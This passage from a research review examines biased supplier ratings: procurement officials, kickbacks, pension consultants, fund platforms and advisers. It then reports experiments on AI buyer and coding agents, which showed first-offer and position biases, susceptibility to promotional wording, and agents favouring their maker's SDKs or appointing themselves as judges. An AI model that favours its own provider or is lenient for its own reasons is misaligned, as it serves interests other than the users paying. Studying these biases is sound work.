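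Recording only failures might have made missing reports a bigger problem, however. Under the present system, people can at least see that a report is missing. If only failures were recorded, a contractor whose failures nobody wrote down would look the same as one that had none. Every report would also be an accusation, so the officers most afraid of a dispute would have the most reason not to report. The 30-day deadline would not help much, because it starts only when the officer has verified the event.

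Officials who monitor carefully would find more faults, so their contractors would look worse. Two of Hawkins's interviewees traced disagreements between raters to poor monitoring of the contractor. If one office inspects every delivery and another inspects one in ten, equally good contractors will get different scores.

Adjusting for the number of contracts is sensible, since a firm with 400 contracts will have more late deliveries than a firm with four, but it leaves small firms' scores largely to luck. Suppose one contract in eight goes wrong at both firms. The large firm will have about 50 failures and a rate close to the true 12.5%. The small firm has a 59% chance of no failures and a 41% chance of a failure rate of at least 25%, twice the true rate.

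The list of events would also have become the new proxy, because a contractor scored only on defects and delays has little to gain from making software that the depot's clerks find easy to use. Holmstrom and Milgrom's home contractor worked carelessly for the same reason when the owner rewarded only speed. The current grades give some credit for exceeding the requirements, but this helps the clerks only if the official knows what they need.

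The plan was better suited to buying boots or spare parts, where delivery dates and defect counts cover most of what a soldier cares about, than to buying research or advice, where someone has to judge the quality of the work. The House draft's category of "failures related to innovation" would have reintroduced that judgment under a different label.

### Telling bribery from carelessness

An official who overpays for office chairs may be taking a bribe or may not have bothered to compare prices, and the bill is the same either way. In their 2009 paper *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, the economists Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti presented a way to tell the two apart. They call waste *active* if the official benefits from it, as with a bribe, and *passive* if nobody in the office does. Passive waste may come from a lack of skill, no incentive to save money,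 or rules that make purchasing cumbersome.

They studied standard goods, such as computers and paper, that Italian public bodies bought between 2000 and 2005. Some bodies paid far more than others for equivalent items. During part of this period, a national purchasing agency, Consip, offered many of the same goods at pre-negotiated prices. Its deals began and ended at different times for different goods, so the economists could compare what each body did with and without the offer.

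Suppose two town halls each pay €120 for a chair, and Consip then offers the same chair for €100. In the first town hall, nobody had looked for a better price. Ordering from Consip is easy and saves €20 a chair, so the staff switch. In the second, the head of purchasing takes a €10 bribe from the seller for every chair. He would lose that money by switching, so he finds a reason to keep buying from the same seller.

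Bandiera, Prat and Valletti found that the bodies that usually paid the highest prices used Consip more than others did. This suggests that most waste was passive, because those bodies had the most to save by using Consip and would have avoided it if most waste were active. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti estimated that passive waste made up 83% of the total.

The study covered simple goods with known prices, which leave less room to hide a bribe than a bridge or a weapons system would. Some honest officials may also have avoided Consip because a local supplier delivered faster or made repairs without charge, and the test could wrongly count their choices as active waste. The 83% figure therefore describes Italian purchases of standard goods and can't be assumed to hold for procurement in general.

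The study measures prices, but the same distinction applies to ratings. If the manager calls poor software satisfactory to save herself 17 hours, the loss would probably count as passive, even though she has a motive. A rule against gifts would not change her grades. Experiments that changed procurement officers' incentives give a better idea of what might change such grades.

If an AI agent left feedback as a client, it would not dread meeting an angry contractor, but it could still be lenient for its own reasons.

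### Kickbacks to purchasing staff

Researchers rarely see bribes directly, because both sides hide them. Shawn Cole and Anh Tran's *Evidence from the Firm* (2011) avoids this problem by using the internal accounts of firms in a developing country in Asia. The firms had recorded the kickbacks they paid to buyers, much as they recorded other sales costs.

Such records are better evidence than surveys, in which people may lie or guess. They also show the payment alongside the sale it helped win. But they come from a few firms that kept accounts of their bribes and let researchers read them, so they can't show how common kickbacks are elsewhere.

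In a separate study of one bribe-paying firm's records, Tran compared ways of awarding government contracts. Auctions decided on price alone reduced the bribes, but auctions that also scored quality did not. An official who scores quality can favour a bidder and defend the choice as a matter of judgment. Price-only auctions are a problem for buyers who care about quality, though, since the lowest bid may come from the firm that cuts the most corners. The American defence act of 2025 moves from lowest cost towards "best value", which gives officials more room both to buy what users need and to favour friends.

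A kickback can distort a supplier's ratings as well as the choice of supplier. If a hospital's purchasing manager takes a $5,000 kickback on a $100,000 cleaning contract, the cleaning firm may recover the money by charging more or sending fewer cleaners. If patients then complain and the manager rates the firm poorly, colleagues will ask why he wants to renew its contract. He therefore needs to rate it well, and it may help him to find fault with its competitors. A bribed official can thus rank a worse supplier above a better one, whereas a careless official tends to blur the differences between them.

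### Loyalty points as a legal kickback

Airlines, hotels and office suppliers often reward the person who places an order, even when an employer pays for it. Economically, this works like a kickback, because the employee who chooses the supplier gets the reward while the employer pays a higher price.

Suppose two flights would suit an employee equally well. One costs $400. The other costs $460 and earns her points that she values at $30. If her employer is paying, she books the second, and the employer spends an extra $60 so that she can gain $30. If she were paying for the trip herself, she would book the first, because the points are worth less to her than the extra fare. This is the own-account comparison from the studies of estate agents. Here the trips are identical, so only who pays can explain the difference.

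Leonardo Basso, Matthew Clements and Thomas Ross modelled frequent-flyer schemes in this way in a 2009 paper, *Moral Hazard and Customer Loyalty Programs*. If only one airline has a scheme, it has an advantage over its rivals. If they all have schemes, fares rise, but the airlines can earn lower profits than they would without schemes because they compete by giving away points. If all airlines gave equal points, the choice between them might be undistorted, as it is with equal commissions in Inderst and Ottaviani's model. Employers would still pay more, because travellers who collect points care less about the fare.

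In practice the rewards are seldom equal for a given traveller. Many schemes give extra benefits to customers who reach a certain number of flights or nights in a year. An employee two flights short of that number with one airline has a strong reason to stay with that airline for the rest of the year, even if a competitor offers the same scheme.

Loyalty points differ from ordinary kickbacks in that the supplier publishes the terms and the employer can forbid staff to keep the points. Many employers see them as a perk for people who are often away from home. American tax authorities generally don't tax the points. For an employee who pays 40% tax on extra earnings, $30 in points is worth as much as a $50 raise. The employer in the example still pays $60 for those points, and employees who choose the most expensive suppliers benefit most.

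Rewards from suppliers can also affect ratings. An office clerk who gets a gift card with each order of printer toner will want the supplier to stay on the company's approved list, so he may give it five stars even if the toner smudges. His colleagues who use the printer have to deal with the smudges and don't get a gift card.

American federal employees may generally accept gifts worth up to $20 at a time, and $50 a year, from a company that does business with their agency. Since the end of 2001 they have also been allowed to keep the frequent-flyer miles they earn on official trips, with no such limit. This gives them a reason to choose airlines for the miles, but the government prevents much of that by negotiating fares in advance and generally requiring staff to fly with the airline that won the route.

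## Fund recommendations checked against later returns

Investment funds report their returns every month or quarter, and databases hold results for funds whether or not anyone recommended them. Researchers can therefore compare the suppliers a rater picked with the ones the rater passed over. They can seldom do this for repair firms or defence contractors, and few agencies record how well a contractor's software works for the clerks who use it. For the consultants who advise pension plans, researchers also have surveys of what the consultants thought of each fund manager, so they can estimate ρ from real ratings instead of assuming a value.

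### What pension consultants reward

Many pension trustees are not investment specialists. They hire a consultant to draw up a shortlist of fund managers from the consultant's own "buy" list, and then choose from that shortlist. The trustees pay for this advice, so the consultant doesn't normally depend on commissions from funds, but some consultants to American public pension plans took kickbacks for recommending certain managers.

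*Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) used yearly surveys of consultants from 1999 to 2011. About 29 consultants answered each year, and by 2011 those surveyed had 90% of the world market. Each named the managers it would recommend for several types of American share fund. They also scored managers on a five-point scale for investment process and service. The researchers saw only totals, so they might know that 14 of 28 consultants recommended a fund, but not which 14.

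They estimated how many more recommendations a fund would get if it moved from the bottom of the rankings to the top on one measure and stayed the same on the others.

| Measure | Extra recommendations, out of about 29 |
|---|---|
| Investment process (consistent philosophy, capable staff, clear decisions) | 6.0 |
| Service (client-relations staff, reports, presentations) | 1.2 |
| Returns over the previous two years | 0.5 |

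Within the service category, the usefulness of a manager's reports made almost no difference to recommendations. On their own, good presentations to consultants added about 1.2 recommendations, more than twice as many as good past returns did. A clear presentation makes the consultant's work easier, but pensioners benefit only if managers who present well also invest well.

None of this proves that consultants acted in bad faith. Past returns are a poor guide to future ones, so it is reasonable to look at how a manager makes decisions. Consultants also give both the scores and the recommendations, so one who has already decided to recommend a manager may score its philosophy highly to match. The figure of 6.0 could therefore overstate how much the investment process influenced the choice.

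When a third of the consultants began recommending a fund, trustees put about $0.8 billion more into it within a year, or roughly 10% of its size.

### How the recommended funds performed

Before fees, the recommended funds returned an average of 7.13% a year, while funds with no recommendation returned 8.13%. Fund size seems to explain the gap. The average recommended fund had $4 billion in assets and the average unrecommended one $0.8 billion, and larger funds tended to do worse. Once Jenkinson and colleagues adjusted for size, the recommended funds did about as well as the others, but not reliably better.

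Consultants had some good reasons to prefer large funds. Trustees generally avoid holding more than a tenth of any one fund, so a big plan can't use small funds. But consultants also save themselves work by monitoring a few large funds for all their clients, and they may find a well-known manager easier to defend if the investment does badly. A procurement official who writes "satisfactory" similarly saves herself trouble.

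Some of the unrecommended funds may never have been realistic candidates, so the researchers also compared funds that had just gained recommendations with funds that had just lost them, since consultants were clearly watching both. Over the next year, the funds that had gained recommendations returned 1.2 percentage points less than those that had lost them, a difference that could be due to chance. CFA Institute's *Picking Winners* (2017), a summary of the published study, reports no evidence that the recommendations add value.

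*Virtual Reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examines recommendations that three leading consultants made from 2006 to 2015, obtained through the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The data covered bonds, property and hedge funds as well as shares. In their marketing, the consultants claimed that their picks beat the market by an average of 1.73 percentage points a year. Compared with similar funds, the picks did 0.20 points worse, though this difference, again, could be due to chance.

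The choice of comparison accounts for much of the discrepancy. All three consultants measured their picks against market indexes, but the average institutional fund in the data also beat its index before fees. Even the funds that consultants told clients to leave beat their indexes by 0.50 points a year. One consultant counted only funds that had kept its top rating for a fixed period, typically five years, so its five-year record left out a fund that it downgraded after four years and nine months. Trustees could not discount all the claims by the same amount, because ranking the consultants by their claims gave a different order from ranking them by their actual results.

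Over five years, 52.3% of the recommended funds beat the median fund of their type. Each consultant recommended about 4% of the available funds. Under the normal distribution used earlier for repair firms, these two figures imply a ρ of about 0.03. If the consultants' ρ had been 0.60, as the property manager's was when speed and quality were unrelated, about 94% of their picks would have beaten the median.

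### Luck, risk and reassurance

A good fund manager can have five bad years, so even an excellent consultant would sometimes pick funds that do badly. Suppose managers' skill varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point of return a year. Luck adds variation of about 3.5 points in any one year, roughly how far the funds in the FCA data differed from their benchmarks, and about 1.6 points in a five-year average. If a consultant knew every manager's skill exactly, her ratings would have a ρ of 0.54 with five-year returns, and about 91% of her picks would beat the median. With that much variation in skill, luck alone can't bring the share down to 52%. If managers differed much less in skill, five-year returns would reveal less about the consultant's ability, but trustees would also gain less from finding the best managers.

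The objection is stronger when the possible benefit is small. After adjusting for size and risk, Jenkinson and colleagues estimated that recommended funds did 0.32 points a year better, with a margin of error from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 0.9. Consultants charge most clients less than 0.1 points a year, and that fee also covers other advice. A gain of 0.1 points could therefore cover the fee but be too small to detect in the data. The evidence against the large gains that consultants advertise is more convincing than the evidence against a small gain.

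Cookson and colleagues found only limited evidence that consultants instead protect clients from risk. Recommended funds stayed slightly closer to their benchmarks than similar funds did, which makes them easier for trustees to monitor, but their returns varied just as much overall. The consultants' negative ratings also did not reliably identify funds that would do badly.

Trustees may also value reassurance, or want someone to blame. A trustee who followed a respected consultant can defend a bad investment more easily than one who chose alone, and pension plans more sensitive to bad publicity are more likely to use consultants. This protection helps the trustee, who is the consultant's client, much more than it helps the plan's members, whose pensions may depend on the returns.

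### Best-buy lists on investment platforms

People who invest their own money often use an online platform, which may offer more than a thousand funds and publish a short list of "best buys". In one British case, about 300,000 customers of the platform Hargreaves Lansdown followed its recommendation and put some $2 billion into a fund run by Woodford Investment Management, which later collapsed.

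*Best buys and own brands* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2019) studied three British platforms from 2006 to 2015. These platforms had two reasons to favour certain funds. They sold their own funds, and until 2014 other fund companies paid them a share of their fees, typically 0.5–0.75% a year of the amount invested. Customers could usually recognise a platform's own brand, but platforms did not disclose the payments.

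The researchers estimated each fund's monthly chance of joining a list, *a*, and of leaving it, *d*. The long-run share of such funds on the list is *a* / (*a* + *d*). For a platform's own funds, *a* was 0.31% and *d* was 1.81%, which gives 14.6%. For otherwise identical funds from other companies, the figures were 0.11% and 2.70%, which gives 3.9%. Paying the platform an extra 0.42% of the money invested had a smaller effect, raising a fund's long-run chance of being on the list from 4.2% to 6.4%.

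A platform might know of strengths in its own funds that don't show up in the data. To test this, Cookson and colleagues looked at ratings from Morningstar, a research company whose analysts assess funds in a similar way but had no stake in these payments. The analysts did not favour the platforms' own funds or funds that paid the platforms more.

A platform's recommendation normally brought a fund a good deal of extra money, but almost none if the fund was the platform's own. Customers did not significantly discount recommendations of funds that paid the platform more.

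Despite these biases, recommended funds beat others of the same type by 0.60 percentage points a year after charges. Much of this advantage came from funds that Morningstar also liked, which made up 60% of the platforms' picks.

| Who recommended the fund | Return compared with similar funds, points a year |
|---|---|
| Platform and Morningstar | 1.06 to 1.62 higher |
| Morningstar only | 0.70 to 1.44 higher |
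| Platform only | About the same |

A customer who picked a fund at random from the list would have done better than one who picked at random from the whole platform, but could have done about as well using Morningstar's ratings. The third row includes a disproportionate number of own-brand funds and funds that paid the platform more. However, in the version they wrote for the FCA, Cookson and colleagues found that the listed funds that paid more did no worse than the other listed funds. The payments influenced which funds were listed but did not clearly make the list worse.

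In *The Effect of Product Recommendations on Online Investor Behaviors*, Zhu, He and Hu (2023) studied a global e-commerce platform and found that investors tended to earn significantly worse returns after buying recommended funds. Poorer investors were the most likely to follow the recommendations.

In April 2014, British rules banned the payments to platforms for new investments. The average annual cost to new investors fell by 0.33 percentage points, partly because platforms replaced expensive funds with cheaper ones. Funds that only the platforms recommended also began to outperform, though the data cover less than two years after the ban. But the platforms also favoured their own funds more strongly than before the ban, when the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance. After it, 12% of own-brand funds were on the lists, compared with less than 4% of others. Platforms may have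 had less reason to recommend other companies' funds once those companies stopped paying for it.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) found that advisers in Canada gave costly advice that self-interest does not easily explain. It used 1999–2013 records from two firms, covering nearly 500,000 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold and had no legal duty to put clients' interests first. If they had recommended expensive funds only for the commission, we would expect them to have bought cheaper ones for themselves, much as estate agents seem to take more care when selling their own houses.

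| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of investments in index or similar passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average yearly charge of funds bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Previous year's performance of funds bought | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
| Yearly return compared with the market, after all costs | −3.22% | −3.01% |

The advisers bought the same kinds of funds for themselves as for their clients, often in the same month. They traded more often than their clients and had a slightly stronger preference for funds with high past returns. They would have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly.

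An adviser might buy an expensive fund just to persuade clients that it is good, or because he earns a commission on his own purchases. Advisers who have left the industry have no clients to persuade and presumably earn no commissions, so their purchases help test these explanations. Linnainmaa and colleagues followed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising, most of whom kept a portfolio at their old firm. These former advisers still bought actively managed funds that were about as expensive for their type as before. Advisers with more of their own money at stake also invested more like their clients.

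The most likely explanation is that these advisers sincerely believed in active management. Their beliefs strongly affected their clients. Clients of advisers whose personal results were in the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of advisers in the top tenth. When an adviser died, retired or left the industry, the clients began to buy what their new adviser was buying.

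An earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, but it attributed most of the differences in advisers' earnings to beliefs. The records come from only two firms, and advisers elsewhere may behave differently.

Banning commissions would not change what a sincere adviser recommends. If he thinks an actively managed fund that charges 2.4% will beat an index fund, he will recommend it whether he is paid a flat fee or a commission. The British ban addressed a different problem, which was that platforms had been responding to payments.

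A ban on commissions could still have a slower effect by changing who becomes an adviser. Someone who believes in cheap index funds may struggle to earn a living from commissions on them, so commissions could leave the profession with more people who sincerely prefer expensive funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest better education or stricter licensing for advisers who hold mistaken beliefs, but a regulator would have to decide which investment beliefs are correct.

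## What AI buyer agents favour without being paid to

An AI buyer agent, like the Canadian advisers who believed in expensive funds, can favour some suppliers for reasons unrelated to payment or the user's needs. This bias may come from the model's training, its instructions or the software around it. Researchers test for it by repeating a purchase many times and changing one detail, such as which seller answers first.

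### The first offer to arrive

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The customers and businesses were invented, and they traded either Mexican food or contractors' services. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

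Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase is worth twice the items' average price to her if it includes everything she wants, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she wants a meal that costs $20 on average and a table outside. If her agent gets both for $18, she gains $22 ($40 minus $18). If it pays $15 for the meal at a restaurant with no outdoor tables, she loses $15.

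The agents ran on models from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and several smaller open models. When the search gave them the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. But every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though it was smaller in some cases. For example, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

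This differs from a preference for the first item in a list. In a separate test, the search returned three identical businesses in varying order. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, though the small model Qwen3-4B favoured the third. An agent can compare all the options in a list, but proposals arrive one after another, and an agent that pays for the first may never consider the rest. Making the agent wait for several proposals might correct the preference for the first one, but shuffling the search results would not.

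Taking the first offer does the customer no harm if it is as good as the others. Suppose instead that five repair firms of differing quality reply to a tenant's agent, and that how fast they reply is unrelated to how well they work. Taking the first reply is then the same as picking at random. An agent that waited and ranked all five with a ρ of 0.60 would gain the tenant 0.70 standard deviations of quality, which in the earlier example is about four more months before the boiler fails again.

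Longer lists of search results also made customers worse off. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with longer lists start more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them. They did not test this explanation separately, and some models may simply make more mistakes with long lists.

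Training can reduce the habit, at least on the selling side. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent that settled with the first of three buyers without approaching the others. The first buyer had a budget of $25.40, while one of the others had $40.11. The agent captured 1.5% of the available gain. After reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for good results, the agent held out for $32.50 and captured 84.7%. This is one example negotiation, but it suggests the habit is not a fixed limit of language models.

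### Where a product sits on the page

Allouah and colleagues showed shopping agents eight products in two rows of four. They assigned positions and badges at random, so product quality could not explain the effects of either.

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 preferred the far left, Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. With Sonnet 4, a product that sold 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would sell about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

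The conditional logit described at the start converts these effects into equivalent price changes. For Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 to a product's value *U*, while multiplying the price by λ changes *U* by −1.623 ln λ. The two cancel when ln λ = 1.060 / 1.623, which gives λ = 1.92. A seller that gains the badge could therefore charge 92% more and sell as often as before.

| Change to the listing | Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
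|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The agents discounted advertising, but sellers often buy a sponsored place because it is near the top of the page. When the effects of the sponsored tag and the position are combined, the seller of a sponsored product in the top row could still charge about 96% more than the seller of an untagged one in the bottom row with Sonnet 4, 64% more with GPT-4.1, and only 4% more with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A supplier can therefore profit from paying the shop even though nobody has paid the agent.

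The "Overall Pick" badge is a rating by another intermediary, the shop. An agent that trusts the badge adopts whatever priorities the shop had when awarding it. In the experiment, the badges were assigned at random, so they carried no information about the products.

Shops rank their products, so the position effect benefits the same sellers each time. If shops arranged products at random, the effect would resemble a rater's random error, lowering ρ without favouring any seller for long. Using several models would partly cancel the column preferences, but all three models prefer the top row.

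Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. The bias also persisted when they received a plain ranked list of product data instead of an image, so it does not come only from how a model reads a web page. Telling the agents to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price, but some position bias remained.

Some agents also missed small but clear advantages. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical ones, Sonnet 4 chose a different product 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 15.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no such mistakes. The explanations from agents that failed these tests sometimes cited a possible display error in the better price or rating, or a preference for the "standard" one.

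### The same shop with a different model

Because models weigh these features differently, a supplier's sales depend on which model does the shopping. Sonnet 4 chose a Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its fitness-watch purchases, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. No model picked the Amazon Basics or Arrow stapler.

Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release during Allouah and colleagues' study. With the same products on sale, the Fitbit Versa lost 25 percentage points of market share, and the most frequently chosen toilet paper changed from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the release favoured those in the top row. A seller who saw only the sales figures might have blamed the product for a drop caused by the model update.

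Sellers can also tailor product titles to a particular model. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI agent rewrite one product's title and told it to use only features the product had. The new title for an Aothia desk mat added the word "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer to the front. The mat's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 points, while the rise with Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 2.0 points and could have been chance. Three-quarters of such rewrites had no clear effect.

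*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices between real New York hotels, showing each choice twice with the order of the hotels reversed. Five small open models took the first hotel 88–100% of the time, so whoever ordered the list would have controlled most of their bookings. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves but differed in what they favoured. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. A company that books 1,000 nights a year would spend $146,000 more with Phi-4 Mini.

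More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict whether they leaned towards low prices or good reviews. Kireyev measured this lean as the amount a model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review score:

willingness to pay = (weight on review score / weight on the logarithm of price) × $250,

where $250 is a typical nightly rate. A model that chooses very consistently has large weights on both, and dividing one by the other removes this effect. The result was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, so a firm that switched to a smaller model to save on computing could end up with dearer hotels.

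Estimates from published studies of human travellers range from zero to about $61, below the figure for every model whose preferences Kireyev could estimate well. This doesn't prove that the models overpay, because the human studies used different methods and nobody has given people the same choices. The dollar figures also depend on the prompt. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut its figure from $1,020 to $147, although the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

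Neither preference is wrong in itself. On a business trip, the employer pays for the room and the employee stays in it, so GPT-5.4's choices would suit the employer and Phi-4 Mini's might suit the employee. If the instructions do not specify whose interests come first, that will depend on which model is used, probably without anyone noticing.

### Putting a price on a sentence

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure how much a single sentence in a listing is worth to the seller. They show a model two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and add a sentence (the cue) to one listing. They then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chooses it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the cue's price-equivalent.

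Suppose the model picks the product with the cue 60% of the time when that product costs 12% more and 40% of the time when it costs 18% more. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at a 15% premium, so the cue is worth 15% of the price. Each product carries the cue equally often and appears first equally often, so that a preference for one product or position isn't mistaken for an effect of the cue.

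The table gives results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, choosing between headphones.

| Sentence added | Chosen at equal prices | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other listing has "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

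At equal prices, the best-seller claim and the neutral sentence look equally powerful. Both win almost every time, because even a trivial reason can decide the choice when nothing else separates the products. A small price difference outweighs the neutral sentence but not the best-seller claim. In the last two rows, the stock warning wins more often at equal prices, but the wording about returns still wins after a much larger price increase.

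A cue with a high price-equivalent has not necessarily misled the agent. If 10,000 customers really chose the headphones, that is some evidence of quality. The two sentences about returns, however, report the same fact, so the 22.3% comes entirely from the wording. The effect of an expert endorsement on GPT-4o depended on the product. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

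Comparing models is harder, because a price-equivalent depends on the model's sensitivity to price as well as on the cue. Amazon's Nova Micro still preferred some products with a cue when they cost more than twice as much. But when the products were identical and had no cues, it chose the one priced 10% higher in 44% of cases, so its high price-equivalents mostly reflect insensitivity to price.

The value of being listed first also depends on the setting. Among models that respond strongly to price, it was worth at most 3.2% in this test, far less than the 113% that Allouah and colleagues calculated for the top row with Sonnet 4. This is probably because Buecheler and colleagues' two products differ in almost nothing but price, whereas the eight in the earlier shop differed in many ways, which left more room for position to affect the choice. Neither percentage should be applied directly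 to a real shop.

### Software from the agent's own maker

A coding agent writes programs for a person or firm and often has to choose which outside services the programs will use. This makes it a buyer agent, because the developer will pay for those services whenever the programs run. Some of the options may come from the company that made the agent. That company earns money if the agent favours its products, even if nobody pays for the recommendation.

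*The Quiet Bundling* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 inside Claude Code and Codex, the command-line programs (wrappers) through which Anthropic and OpenAI offer their models to programmers. In the first experiment, the agents graded 25 pieces of code that the researchers had randomly labelled as the work of Claude, Codex, a human or an unnamed author. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code with its own company's label.

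The agents then had to add an AI feature to 25 unfinished programs and could use any company's software development kit (the code that connects a program to a service). Claude chose Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the prompt described the competitor's kit as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched, but Claude still chose Anthropic's in 88% of cases.

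Without the wrapper, the same Opus 4.6 chose Anthropic's kit only 22% of the time and chose OpenAI's more often. With the favourable description of OpenAI's kit, the figure for Anthropic's fell to 16%. Most of Claude's apparent preference for Anthropic's kit therefore came from the wrapper.

Claude Code's wrapper gives the model general instructions and a list of skills, one of which covers work with Anthropic's tools. In its written reasoning, Claude cited this skill as a reason to use Anthropic's models. It also remarked that the benchmark figures, which the researchers had invented, seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI. The experiment removed the whole wrapper, so it can't show how much of the effect came from that skill. Removing only the skill would test this better.

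In a third experiment, the agents had to appoint an AI model as judge in matters such as contract disputes and clinical trials. With no list to choose from, both nearly always appointed their own model. When the prompt recommended a competitor, Claude still appointed itself 92% of the time inside the wrapper, but only 7% outside it.

Fair grading and a biased choice can therefore exist in the same agent. A grade answers a question about one piece of work, while an agent that must pick a supplier may simply use the one its surroundings mention. If it considers two kits equally good, it can give both the same score and still choose its maker's every time. Someone who audited only the scores would find nothing wrong. (The agents graded code and chose kits, so a closer test would ask them to grade the kits as well.)

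A high share of purchases does not prove favouritism, because the maker's product may be the popular choice anyway. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, allow for this by subtracting the share that models with no tie to any of the competing providers give to the same products. They compared ten models linked to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba with three that had no such link, on 20 tasks for which several providers offer a comparable service. (OpenAI's models counted as linked to Microsoft's cloud services as well.)

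When the models only wrote a piece of code, six of the ten significantly favoured their own provider. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest excess, at 18.8 percentage points, and this rose to 39.2 points when it worked as an agent and built a set of ten files. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the excess rose from 7.9 to 18.2 points. Showing the models a list of alternatives reduced the preference in some cases and increased it in others.

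An early choice also influenced later, unrelated ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, 90.3% of its choices in files for separate tasks, such as translation or storage, were also Google services. A developer who checked only the last file might think the agent was matching the rest of the project. Keeping to one provider can be convenient, but it makes leaving that provider more expensive. Catal and colleagues measured only the choices, so their results do not show that any company trained its models to behave this way.

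### Which findings apply to newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer flagship models since these experiments, and most of the findings have not been tested on them. However, some findings had already held after at least one change of model.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports preregistered tests in which GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini chose between software tools based on descriptions written by the tools' providers. When the descriptions were identical, the models chose the tool listed first about 72 percentage points more often than the one listed second. Adding praise to a tool's description raised its share of choices by about 43 points, and sometimes drew the models towards a tool that could not do the job. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude favoured the tool listed second. A warning in the instructions changed the behaviour of only one model in five.

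| Finding | Main models tested | Evidence from later models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first proposal | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | No direct repeat; training changed one seller's agent |
| Position on a page | Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | A strong order effect in GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini |
| Effect of promotional wording | GPT-4o and others | Praise also moved GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini |
| Different purchases by different models | Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Found again among 28 models, including GPT-5.4 |
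| Choosing the maker's own software | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 | Found in GPT-5.4 Mini; *The Quiet Bundling* also reports a repeat on the newest models of its time |

The later tests support the general finding that order and wording matter, but not the older percentages. Two of the models were also small versions, which may be easier to sway than the full ones.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports tests of whether language models trust human experts more than algorithms, first run in 2024 and repeated in January 2026 with newer models from the same families. The results were noticeably different, with the newer models better at betting on whichever of the two had the stronger record. A buyer who wants to know what an agent favours therefore needs to test the version in use and retest after an update.

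### Do simulated shops predict real purchases?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented shops or written descriptions of products. Simulation suits AI buyers better than human ones in one respect, because a researcher can test the same model that will later do the shopping, whereas a person in a laboratory may behave differently when spending her own money. *SimGym* (2026) addresses a harder problem, using AI agents to predict how human customers will react to a change in a shop's website. It notes that no earlier work had shown that such simulations predict how real customers behave in working shops. Even if simulations of human customers fail to do this, tests of AI buyers could still predict how those buyers behave.

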